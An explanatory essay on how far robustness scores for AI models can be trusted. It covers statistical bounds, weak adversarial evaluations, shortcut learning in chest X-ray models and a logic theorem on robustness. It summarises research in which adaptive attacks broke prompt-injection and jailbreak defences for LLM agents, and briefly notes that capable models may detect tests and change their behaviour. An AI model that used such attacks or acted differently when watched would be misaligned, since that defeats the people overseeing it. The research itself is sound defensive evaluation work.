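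### What the tester knew beforehand

The 275-million-mile calculation assumes that nobody knew anything about a driverless car before it went onto the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post by a researcher who, with colleagues, had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. On this view, the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify.

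Bayesian statistics offers a way to calculate this. The tester writes down how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, which is called a prior, and updates these probabilities with the results. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior counts as b earlier trials without a failure. After n real trials without a failure, the tester is 95% sure that the failure rate is below

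3 / (b + n)

With b = 27,000, a test of 3,000 cases, a tenth of what the tester would otherwise need, is enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But that prior means the tester was already 95% sure before the test that the rate was below 3/27,000, or 1 in 9,000, so the test has barely changed the tester's mind. A sceptic who sets b at zero gets a bound of 1 in 1,000 from the same results. In Littlewood and Strigini's more extreme example, a tester who claims after a 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours must essentially have believed it at the start.

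The prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as the supplier's record. If all of a supplier's n earlier products met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

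For a classifier, robustness measurements could be another source of the prior. Dong and colleagues suggest that their estimates, which combine robustness with the operational profile, can supply the prior for a later Bayesian assessment of the whole vehicle. This seems a better use of a robustness score than treating it as a final judgement, because road tests can then confirm or contradict it. But any mistake in the profile or in the robustness tests carries over into the prior. The tester must also avoid counting evidence twice, for example by using the same photographs to set the prior and to update it.

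### Variation between training runs

Developers usually start training from random numbers and show the model its examples in random order. If they repeat the process with a different seed, the number that determines these random choices, they get a different model. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much this matters by running 186 experiments, each with 100 seeds and everything else unchanged. Some of their results for image classifiers are:

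| Network | Test set | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 1.03 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 3.19 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 6.58 points |
| ResNet101 | Oxford Flowers | 81% | 9.02 points |

Part of the wide gap on Oxford Flowers probably comes from its small test set of 1,020 images, where each image counts for about a tenth of a percentage point. But the gap differs a lot between networks on both CIFAR test sets, which have 10,000 images each.

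Neither a network's size nor its average accuracy reliably predicted how much its results varied. For image classifiers, Coakley and Gundersen found no significant relationship between average accuracy and the gap. Models that forecast time series, such as electricity and traffic data, produced 2.83 unusually bad runs per 100, compared with 1.0 for image classifiers.

These figures are for ordinary accuracy on unmodified data, so they don't show how much a robustness score would vary. The study also changed only the seed, but hardware and software can affect the result too. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier work in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%. The second figure matters more to the eye clinic, because sensitivity is the accuracy for a single class.

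A clinic that tests the exact model it will use doesn't need to know how other training runs turned out. Variation between runs matters when a supplier publishes the score of one run and sells the model from another, or claims that its training method is better than a rival's. Coakley and Gundersen describe two systems for recognising names in text with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When researchers reran both with many random seeds, the system with the lower published score generally did better. A supplier can also train 100 versions and report the best, but then some of the reported advantage is luck and will disappear on new data.

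### When a test result expires

After an update, the model in use is no longer the one the tester tested. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If a supplier finds one failure in 30,000 trials, retrains the model to correct it and then claims "no failures in 30,000", neither model has that record, because the original failed once and the retrained one hasn't been through the trials.

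Some of the old evidence can survive an update if the tester compares the two versions. The new version can only fail where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old pedestrian detector had no failures in 30,000 independent scenes, which bounds its failure rate at 0.01% with 95% confidence. The supplier runs both versions on 3,000 new scenes and they never disagree, which bounds the rate of disagreement at 0.1% with the same confidence. The new version's failure rate is then at most 0.11%, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. That is eleven times the old bound, but the comparison takes little effort because the tester has to work out the correct answer only for scenes where the versions disagree.

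A result can also become outdated even if the model stays the same. If fog becomes more common in the inland town, the old error rates still apply, and the town can recalculate the total with the new frequencies. If a new windscreen changes what glare looks like to the camera, the 20% no longer applies and somebody has to measure it again. Attack results can become outdated as soon as someone invents a better attack. Dong and colleagues propose monitoring the key quantities in their calculation during use, so that the reliability estimate changes along with the conditions.

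The eye clinic can watch for some of this without diagnoses, for example by recording each month what share of its photographs are dim. To notice that the classifier has started missing more patients, the clinic has to check some of the classifier's answers. With the old camera in the dim room, 1.7% of the patients the classifier cleared had retinopathy. A specialist who examines 300 randomly chosen patients cleared under those conditions should find about five missed cases. If she finds 15, the clinic has strong evidence that the old test result no longer applies.

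## Why do models with good robustness scores still fail?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for a mistake in the design of the test. If a supplier attacks the eye classifier with a method that can't find its weaknesses, 30,000 failed attacks are little evidence of robustness, and running more won't help.

### Weak attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have found this mistake many times in defences against adversarial attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine methods from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers argued that their methods worked even against an attacker who knew the model and the defence. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the nine completely and one partly. The results for four of them were:

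| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under attack, as published | Accuracy under attack, retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding the colour values ("thermometer encoding"), with training against attacks | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Replacing the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean pieces, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
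| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Most attacks on image classifiers search for a harmful change step by step, using the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input would affect the model's error. The seven defences made the gradient useless, sometimes unintentionally. The harmful changes still existed, but the searches no longer found them, so the developers wrongly concluded that their models were robust. The developers of the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

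Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search has failed in this way:

- An attacker who knows little about the model does better than one who knows everything.
- Random changes cause errors where a guided search found none.
- Some attacks still fail when the attacker may change the image without limit. An attacker who can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog should always succeed.

The thermometer encoding paper contained the first of these signs. An attack that used no knowledge of the defended model cut the model's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack, with full access, left it at 80%.

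Two of the nine methods held up in the retest. One was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other, a variant of adversarial training, scored 15%, close to its published 16%.

Athalye and colleagues recommended *adaptive* attacks, which a tester designs after studying the finished defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose developers had tried such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most gave no more protection than an undefended baseline.

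They did this with existing techniques. Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke someone else's, without adapting it. Others had used needlessly complicated attacks, or attacks that maximised a quantity that didn't reliably lead to wrong answers. Developers contacted before publication accepted the results in every case except one, where nobody replied.

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't show how often published scores are wrong. Croce and Hein made a broader check in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). They ran AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, which they created, on more than 50 models from 35 defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 points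 in 13 of 49 cases and 30 points in 8. Most of the published scores were too high by 10 points or less, but a buyer could not tell which ones.

A standard test like this catches many weak evaluations with little effort, but it can't replace adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues say these can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they examined. Even the best attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

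### Weak attacks on language models

Researchers who work on language models have repeated the mistake. Many test a defence with a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models, or with general-purpose attacks run on little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

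Two of the 12 defences are meant to protect agents from instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read. Spotlighting marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark, the attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Their adapted attacks on the same benchmark succeeded over 95% of the time against both defences. The defences and the benchmark hadn't changed, so the increase must come from the attacks.

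A defence can also depend on secrecy. MELON, another of the 12, runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden request and compares the two runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when designed without knowledge of MELON and 95% when designed with full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped a little, but 76% is still far too high for an agent that can send emails or delete files.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers recommend that developers use people as well as automated attacks to test a defence, and tell those people how it works. Human testing is expensive and people differ in skill, so two developers who follow this advice may get quite different results.

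These retests don't show how likely an ordinary attacker is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In tests of filters that screen prompts, the attacker could also see how confident the filter was. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of computers. That is a reasonable standard for a bank, but a small clinic may have no attacker willing to use that much computing power.

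*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, finds that many kinds of defence are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It concludes that current techniques can provide "bounded rather than absolute robustness" against strong attackers.

### Changes that nobody tested

A thorough tester can still test the wrong changes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a retinopathy model that struggled with poorly lit photographs in Thailand. They observed the work at 11 clinics across the country and interviewed the nurses.

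The system did not grade photographs below a minimum image quality, which clinics with few resources often couldn't meet. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes eight months of visits in which the researchers saw poor lighting, ungradable images, network delays and hardship for patients. Better accuracy on blurred photographs would not have shortened the delays, and it would have helped with the poor images only if the system had accepted them.

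The supplier's score may even rise when the classifier rejects more photographs. Suppose, as before, that the eye classifier rejects 25 of 100 photographs and gets 69 of the other 75 right, which is 92%. The supplier then relaxes the quality standard, so that the classifier rejects only 5 photographs and gets 84 of the other 95 right. Its accuracy falls to 88%, but 84 patients receive a correct result instead of 69. Whether the clinic should prefer the second version depends on how many of its 11 wrong results are missed cases, and on what happens to patients whose photographs are rejected.

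Beede and colleagues recommend studying how people use a system, as well as measuring its accuracy, before releasing it widely. Beede, the lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that such studies look at how staff deliver care, so that developers can see where an algorithm might help or get in the way. Observation can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor way to measure how often they occur or how many diseased eyes the model misses. The clinic needs a study with known diagnoses to measure those.

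*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports results for 7,651 patients screened in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep learning system gave its results on the spot, and its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients. An ungradable image was one of the grounds for referral, so a bad photograph did not lead to a false all-clear. Regional specialists also checked every image as a precaution.

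This is much better evidence than a test on altered photographs, because the study included the cameras, rooms and patients of an actual programme. But it began before Beede and colleagues published their findings, so it can't show how much their recommendations helped. Specialists also checked every image, so the study didn't test doctors relying on the system alone. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* says that the data support the system's robustness, but that the lessons about delivering care are more valuable and important questions remain open.

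### Right answers from the wrong features

A model may also pass a test because it has learned something that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated models that detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Vandenburgh's example of the space above patients' shoulders comes from this research.

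Early in the pandemic, developers often collected X-rays of Covid patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues imitated this in their first dataset, which combined 408 Covid images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 Covid-free images from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, therefore separated the two groups perfectly.

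A neural network of a kind used in several published Covid detectors did very well on new images from the dataset it was trained on. On a second dataset, from the region of Valencia in Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. A model trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images with and without Covid came from more similar sources than those in the first dataset.

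DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the drop. One was model complexity, but the simpler models they tried, which might have learned fewer irrelevant details, did no better. The other was that the Spanish Covid patients might have had less visible disease, since they were diagnosed by laboratory tests. The drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid.

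To find out what the model was using to detect Covid, the researchers first mapped the parts of each X-ray that most influenced its answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a second network to alter X-rays without Covid until they resembled X-rays with it. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also frequently added or removed the letters.

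Such methods only suggest what a model may be using, so DeGrave and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they swapped the letters between a Covid image and an image without Covid. The model's estimated odds of Covid rose for the image that received the letters typical of Covid images and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

A model can get a good robustness score while relying on a shortcut if the shortcut survives the changes made in the test. If every photograph of a diseased eye in a supplier's data came from a hospital whose camera prints the date in the corner, the classifier could learn to look for the date. The supplier could blur or darken the photographs, and the classifier would still give the right answers as long as the date remained visible. It might score very well and be useless at a clinic whose camera prints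 no date.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital may not be enough to expose its shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women have Covid at both hospitals, a model can improve its score at both without looking for signs of disease. Patient positioning also differed consistently in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their model's performance came from genuine signs of Covid.

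They would require developers to examine which features a model uses before anyone deploys it in medicine. That seems right when the data are this lopsided, but developers can only find features that somebody thinks to check. They also recommend collecting training images the same way the clinic will collect them. This addresses the cause, though differences can easily remain, as the Spanish dataset shows.

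Other researchers have tried to find shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as the sharpness of an image. If a network that detects only sharpness can separate the Covid images from the rest, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset put together by computer scientists, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A clean result rules out only shortcuts based on the properties that the networks detect.

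*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that checks large collections of X-rays and selects some for human review. It notes that shortcuts aren't confined to Covid and that adding more data does not necessarily help. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that relied partly on hooks at the edges of the images. Training it on a hundred thousand more images with the same hooks would only have made it rely on them more.

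### Training for the test

When a score decides which model people publish or buy, developers have a reason to improve the score itself. This can make the score misleading even if nobody cheats. The developers of thermometer encoding trained their best model against the same attack they later used to test it, and it scored 80%. Under a stronger attack it scored 30%, below the 47% that ordinary adversarial training achieved with the same limit on how much the attack could change the input. A buyer who compared 80% with 47% would have chosen the weaker model.

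Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested also relied on training with examples of attacks. For one, MetaSecAlign, the developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against another, Circuit Breakers, adapted attacks succeeded every time on the HarmBench requests. For a fourth defence, developers had used known attacks to optimise a protective instruction placed before the user's prompt, and attacks in the retest succeeded 98% of the time.

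It is hard to tell whether these defences failed because they were tuned to the old attacks or because the original tests were weak, since the retests used attacks that were both new to the defence and stronger. A clean comparison would use new attacks that are no stronger than the old ones. Nasr and colleagues still have good reason to suspect overfitting, meaning that the models learned particular examples instead of a general lesson. Public collections of attacks are small, and real attackers look for prompts that aren't in them. In most applications of machine learning, a model that handles only familiar cases is still useful for those cases, but in security the attacker can avoid them.

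The same thing can happen with natural changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended their corruption benchmark for models that had not trained on its corruptions. A supplier who adds the benchmark's types of blur and fog to the training data will get a better score, but the improvement may not extend to a scratched lens.

Training on the tested changes can help the buyer. If the supplier adds photographs taken with the clinic's old camera in its dim room, the classifier may do better on new patients under those conditions. But the clinic would be wrong to treat that result as evidence about the camera it will buy next year. Training on the tested changes makes the score weaker evidence about untested ones, so a buyer who expects other changes should ask what the supplier trained on.

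One remedy is to keep some changes secret. The clinic could borrow a third camera and not tell the supplier about it until after the test. If the supplier then retrains the classifier in response to the results, the third camera no longer tests it on an unseen change, and the clinic needs a fourth. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that after any change to a defence, the tester has to design a new attack for the changed version.

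*EvalSafetyGap* separates secret attacks from adaptive ones. Secret attacks, which the developer has never seen, test whether a defence works across a declared range of attacks. Adaptive attacks test what happens when someone responds to the defence, which a secret list of attacks can't show.

According to Nasr and colleagues, training makes a model meaningfully robust only if developers keep searching for new harmful inputs as the model learns, instead of preparing a fixed set in advance. Even then, the model is robust only to the kinds of attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues add that if training limits the size of input changes by one measure, it gives limited protection against attacks limited by another.

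### A score for a different system

A robustness score applies to a particular combination of model and surrounding software, and changing either can change the result. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it. The Mistral result is provisional because the study used simple rules to judge which attacks had succeeded. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to newer ones. But a supplier who tested the defence only on Llama could accurately report a 40-point reduction, while a customer who ran it on Mistral might gain nothing.

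A buyer cannot calculate a system's robustness by multiplying the failure rates of its model and its filter, because an attacker will look for requests that get past both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when developers combined several filters.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations cover a model's outputs in controlled settings, while people's trust depends on what happens when an organisation uses the whole system. That depends on who has access, what safeguards surround the model and how staff oversee it. The paper calls for evaluators to examine the system in use, but cites research showing that auditing tools tend to cover separate stages of development rather than the whole process.

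Three models, four filters and five sets of instructions make 60 combinations, and nobody will test them all with expert attackers. A customer needs to test only the combination it will use, and to test again whenever any part changes. A supplier's robustness claim should therefore name the surrounding software and its settings as well as the model.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also warn that more capable models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. They point to the lack of monitoring after deployment. Monitoring would record how a model behaves in real cases, but it finds failures only after they happen.

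### The case for robustness scores

Researchers discovered most of these failures by measuring robustness better, so the failures are not a reason to stop measuring it. For example, DeGrave and colleagues measured their X-ray model's robustness to a distribution shift by testing it on images from Spain, and the lost performance gave them a reason to look for shortcuts.

Scores from a fixed test also let people compare models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench covers more than 120 defended models and shows the best known estimate of each one's robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score. The ranking is still right if every score is about 5 points too high, but it can be wrong if one developer has tuned a model to the test, as with thermometer encoding. The best known estimate may reveal this once somebody has tried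 a better attack.

Rankings of language models need more care, because evaluators must decide whether each reply is harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that its ranking of seven models depended on how it measured attack success. Automatic judges are machine learning models too, so attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, which is sensible but slow.

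Fixed tests also let researchers estimate progress, which they couldn't do without a shared dataset and a shared limit on how much an attack can change each image. In 2018, an adversarially trained model correctly classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. In July 2026, the best model on RobustBench correctly classified 75.28% under almost the same limit. The attacks were not identical, so the 28-point gain is approximate.

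The low attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned may still be accurate for unsophisticated attackers. A defence that stops 99% of published attacks probably stops most people who copy a prompt from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against such attackers. Developers are wrong to present that figure as protection against everyone.

A bad robustness score is more conclusive than a good one, because a single successful attack proves that a defence can be bypassed, while failed attacks never prove that it can't. When every attack fails, the evaluation does no more than "fail to prove that the defense is broken", in the words of Nasr and colleagues.

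With natural changes, rejecting a claim can also take far less data than confirming one. If the supplier claims a sensitivity of at least 85% in the dim room and the clinic measures 86%, it needs thousands of patients with retinopathy to confirm the claim. But if the classifier flags only 60 of the first 100 such patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, and the clinic can reject the claim and send the classifier back.

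## Can everything we trust a model to do be robust?

Some robustness claims are false of every useful model. Suppose a classifier receives a number from 0 to 1 and answers "yes" if it is above 0.5. Its developer wants to guarantee that no "yes" becomes a "no" when the number changes by 0.1 or less. The classifier answers "yes" to 0.9, so it must also answer "yes" to 0.8. By the same reasoning, it must answer "yes" to 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0. A classifier can meet this guarantee only by giving every number the same answer. Reducing the margin to 0.001 increases the number of steps in the argument from nine to 900 but doesn't change the conclusion.

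Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a general version of this argument. It makes three assumptions:

- Trustworthy behaviour is robust on every input the model is meant to handle.
- A behaviour is robust if it survives every change smaller than a fixed margin.
- The inputs are connected, meaning that one can gradually change any of them into any other without leaving the set the model is meant to handle.

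So the only trustworthy behaviours are those the model always or never shows. By this standard, an eye classifier that refers some patients and clears others can't be trusted to do either.

Connectedness is the easiest assumption to doubt. Hornischer finds it fairly plausible for realistic pictures of handwritten digits, where a 1 can slowly turn into a 7. But a chain of similar inputs is enough, even if the inputs don't vary continuously. Suppose a language model answers "yes" when a patient asks whether 500 mg of a drug is safe. If every "yes" has to stay the same when the dose changes by 1 mg, the model must also answer "yes" for 50,000 mg.

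### Four principles that conflict

Hornischer's main theorem relies on some basic logic and four principles that seem reasonable on their own. It leaves open what robustness and trustworthiness are, and does not assume a fixed margin or connected inputs.

Below, φ stands for a behaviour, such as answering "refer", and □φ means that the model shows φ robustly. The sign ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", → means "if … then", and E means "on at least one input". T is the set of trustworthy behaviours. Factivity applies to every behaviour, and the other principles apply to the behaviours in T.

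| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it. | □φ → φ |
| Robustness | If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly. | φ → □φ |
| Countermodels | If the model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input on which it robustly fails to show it. | ¬φ → E□¬φ |
| Moore-closure | If φ is trustworthy, so is "φ, or robustly not φ". | if φ is in T, so is φ ∨ □¬φ |

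Countermodels requires clear negative cases. A digit classifier may not clearly separate a 1 from a 7, but there should be some image, perhaps a completely black one, that it robustly doesn't classify as a 7. Moore-closure concerns the formula φ ∨ □¬φ, which is true of a photograph if the classifier already answers "refer" or if no small change could make it do so. A clinic that trusts the classifier's referrals would presumably also want to trust that nobody can easily trick it into making one.

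Hornischer proves that these principles together make every trustworthy behaviour *trivial*. A behaviour φ is trivial if □φ and ◇φ are true of exactly the same inputs, where ◇φ means ¬□¬φ ("the model doesn't robustly fail to show φ"). With a fixed margin, a model that shows a trivial behaviour on one input similar to the current one shows it on all such inputs. A trivial behaviour therefore has no decision boundary, the line where a model's answer changes.

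To see why, suppose "refer" is trustworthy and some photograph is borderline. The classifier doesn't refer the photograph, but it doesn't robustly withhold the referral either.

1. By Moore-closure, "refer, or robustly don't refer" is also trustworthy. It is false of the borderline photograph.
2. By Countermodels, it must then be *robustly* false of some photograph. On that photograph, the classifier would robustly combine two behaviours: not referring, and not robustly withholding the referral.
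3. A model that robustly combines two behaviours shows each of them robustly. So the classifier robustly withholds the referral.
4. By Factivity, it also shows the second behaviour, so it does *not* robustly withhold the referral. This contradicts step 3.

Therefore, no photograph can be borderline, because the classifier's decisions not to refer are robust and, by the Robustness principle, so are its decisions to refer.

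The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, which the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963 after an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church, suggested it. The paradox shows that if every truth can be known, every truth already is known. If p is a truth that nobody knows, then "p is true and nobody knows it" is also a truth, so somebody could know it. But that person would know p, which would make "nobody knows it" false. Hornischer replaces "somebody knows" with "the model robustly shows".

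Countermodels looks like the weakest principle. It is reasonable for "refer", but the proof applies it to the compound behaviour from Moore-closure. There it requires a photograph that stays borderline under every small change, which one wouldn't expect of a borderline case.

### Three readings of "robust"

Hornischer tests the principles on three definitions of robustness, and for the first two counts every robust behaviour as trustworthy. They give different results for the classifier that answers "yes" above 0.5:

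| A "yes" is robust if | Numbers with a robust "yes" |
|---|---|
| it survives every change of up to 0.1 | above 0.6 |
| it survives every change up to some size, however small | above 0.5 |
| it survives more than 70% of random changes of up to 0.1 | above 0.54 |

With a fixed margin, all four principles hold, so the theorem implies triviality. Inputs form clusters within which any input can be reached from any other in steps smaller than the margin, and a trustworthy behaviour is either present or absent throughout a cluster. Hornischer considers this definition too strong because, in many tasks, both positive and negative cases can lie within the margin of a single input.

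The classifier passes if each input may have its own margin. For example, 0.51 has a margin of just under 0.01, and 0.5001 has one of just under 0.0001. Countermodels fails because 0.5 is the only borderline number, and every number has non-borderline numbers arbitrarily close to it. This definition also doesn't require choosing a measure of distance, since all the usual ones give the same result.

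But this definition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a neural network computes the probability that a picture shows a stop sign, and answers "yes" when the probability is above 0.9. Typical networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change to the picture will keep the probability above 0.9, and every "yes" has some margin. Hornischer points out that any such network meets the definition, however badly its developer trained it. The margin may be smaller than a computer can represent. Setting a minimum margin would bring back the first definition and its problems.

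The remaining definition counts a behaviour as robust if it is likely to persist under nearby changes, which is the idea behind the probabilistic robustness metric. This definition also suits language models, whose output is partly random. For example, a model asked for an interesting fact about Paris robustly mentions Paris if its answer is likely enough to do so. Factivity fails under this definition, because a behaviour can be likely nearby but absent on the input itself. Hornischer shows that a weaker version of Factivity is enough for the proof and holds under conditions he considers plausible. Under those conditions, a developer still has to give up one of the other principles to avoid triviality.

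He gives an example with two inputs, a and b, where the model answers "yes" only on a. A random change leaves a unchanged with probability 3/4 and b unchanged with probability 1/2. With a threshold of two-thirds, the "yes" on a is robust and the "no" on b isn't. The behaviour isn't trivial, but Countermodels fails because the "no" isn't robust on any input. A clinic would be unlikely to want an eye classifier like this, because its referrals would be robust but none of its all-clears would be.

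In the table, the probabilistic definition gives a more natural result, with a robust "yes" above 0.54 and a robust "no" below 0.46. But then the Robustness principle fails instead, since a "yes" at 0.52 stays the same under only 60% of the changes. A probability threshold also causes problems when we combine claims. A classifier that keeps its diagnosis under 75% of changes and its image-quality rating under 75% might keep both under only 50%.

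Hornischer concludes that a fixed margin is too strong, a separate margin for each input is too weak, and the probabilistic definition is a promising start on something in between. That seems fair, though his theorem doesn't show that the probabilistic definition gives a clinic what it needs.

### When there is a gap between the classes

The stepping argument fails when there is a gap in the inputs. If the classifier only receives numbers from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1, every "yes" stays a "yes" when the input changes by 0.1. The behaviour is still trivial in the technical sense, since the answer is constant within each cluster, but here that is what the developer wants. Hornischer accepts this and objects only that many tasks have no such gap.

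An attacker could still push 0.7 down to 0.6, inside the gap, where the answer is "yes". The argument stops there because the altered number doesn't have to withstand a second change. Testers measure robust accuracy in the same way, starting from real test images and limiting the total change to each. The theorem therefore allows a robust accuracy of 100% on a test set, but rules out a guarantee that *every* answer the model could give, including its answers to altered images, has the same margin.

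### "Unsure" as a third answer

Where there is no natural gap, a developer can create one by letting the model abstain. If the classifier answers "no" below 0.44, "yes" above 0.56 and "unsure" in between, no change of 0.1 can turn a "yes" into a "no".

The theorem still holds, because "unsure" has boundaries too. A change from 0.57 to 0.55 turns "yes" into "unsure", so "yes" still isn't robust in the original sense. The developer has to settle for a weaker guarantee, that no change within the margin turns "yes" into "no" or "no" into "yes". *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) defines global robustness as the requirement that two inputs within the margin of each other get the same answer unless one of them gets the extra class, which signals that the model can't certify the input.

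For an eye clinic the weaker guarantee is probably enough, provided that photographs marked "unsure" go to a specialist, which takes up the specialist's time. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that abstention can make robust classification possible where it otherwise isn't, but warns that a model with a high abstention rate also abstains on natural inputs and becomes useless. A supplier should therefore report both how robust the classifier is and how often it abstains on ordinary photographs.

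The classifier also has to recognise which inputs are near a boundary. Computing the exact distance is generally infeasible for neural networks, but *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a simple method of attacking each input as it arrives and abstaining if the attack changes the answer. A weak attack can miss a nearby boundary, so this method has the same flaw as a weak robustness test.

Abstaining only on manipulated inputs is also harder than it sounds. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that a model that either answers correctly or rejects the input, under every change up to size ε, can be converted into a classifier that answers correctly under every change up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. To classify an altered input, the converted classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the first model accepts, and gives that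 model's answer. The search always succeeds because the unaltered input is within range and the first model accepts it. Any input it finds is within ε of the unaltered one, so the first model's answer is correct.

The search may take impractically long, so the result doesn't rule out good detectors, but buyers can use it to check a supplier's claim. A supplier who reports 95% robustness with rejection on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 16 grey levels, implies that a slow classifier could reach 95% for changes of up to 8. The best published classifier at that limit scored about 75%, so the claim needs unusually good evidence.

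### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Whether real data have gaps between classes also matters in a dispute over whether adversarial training must make models less accurate on ordinary images, as it often does. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, but lowered it when there were many. They argue that the loss may be unavoidable, and prove that it is for one invented dataset.

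A medical version of their example could have one strong sign that gives the right diagnosis for 95% of patients, and 10,000 weak measurements. Each weak measurement averages +0.03 in sick patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, each is almost worthless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it gives the right diagnosis about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.06 can make a sick patient's weak measurements look exactly like a healthy patient's, but can hardly change the strong sign, which is either +1 or −1.

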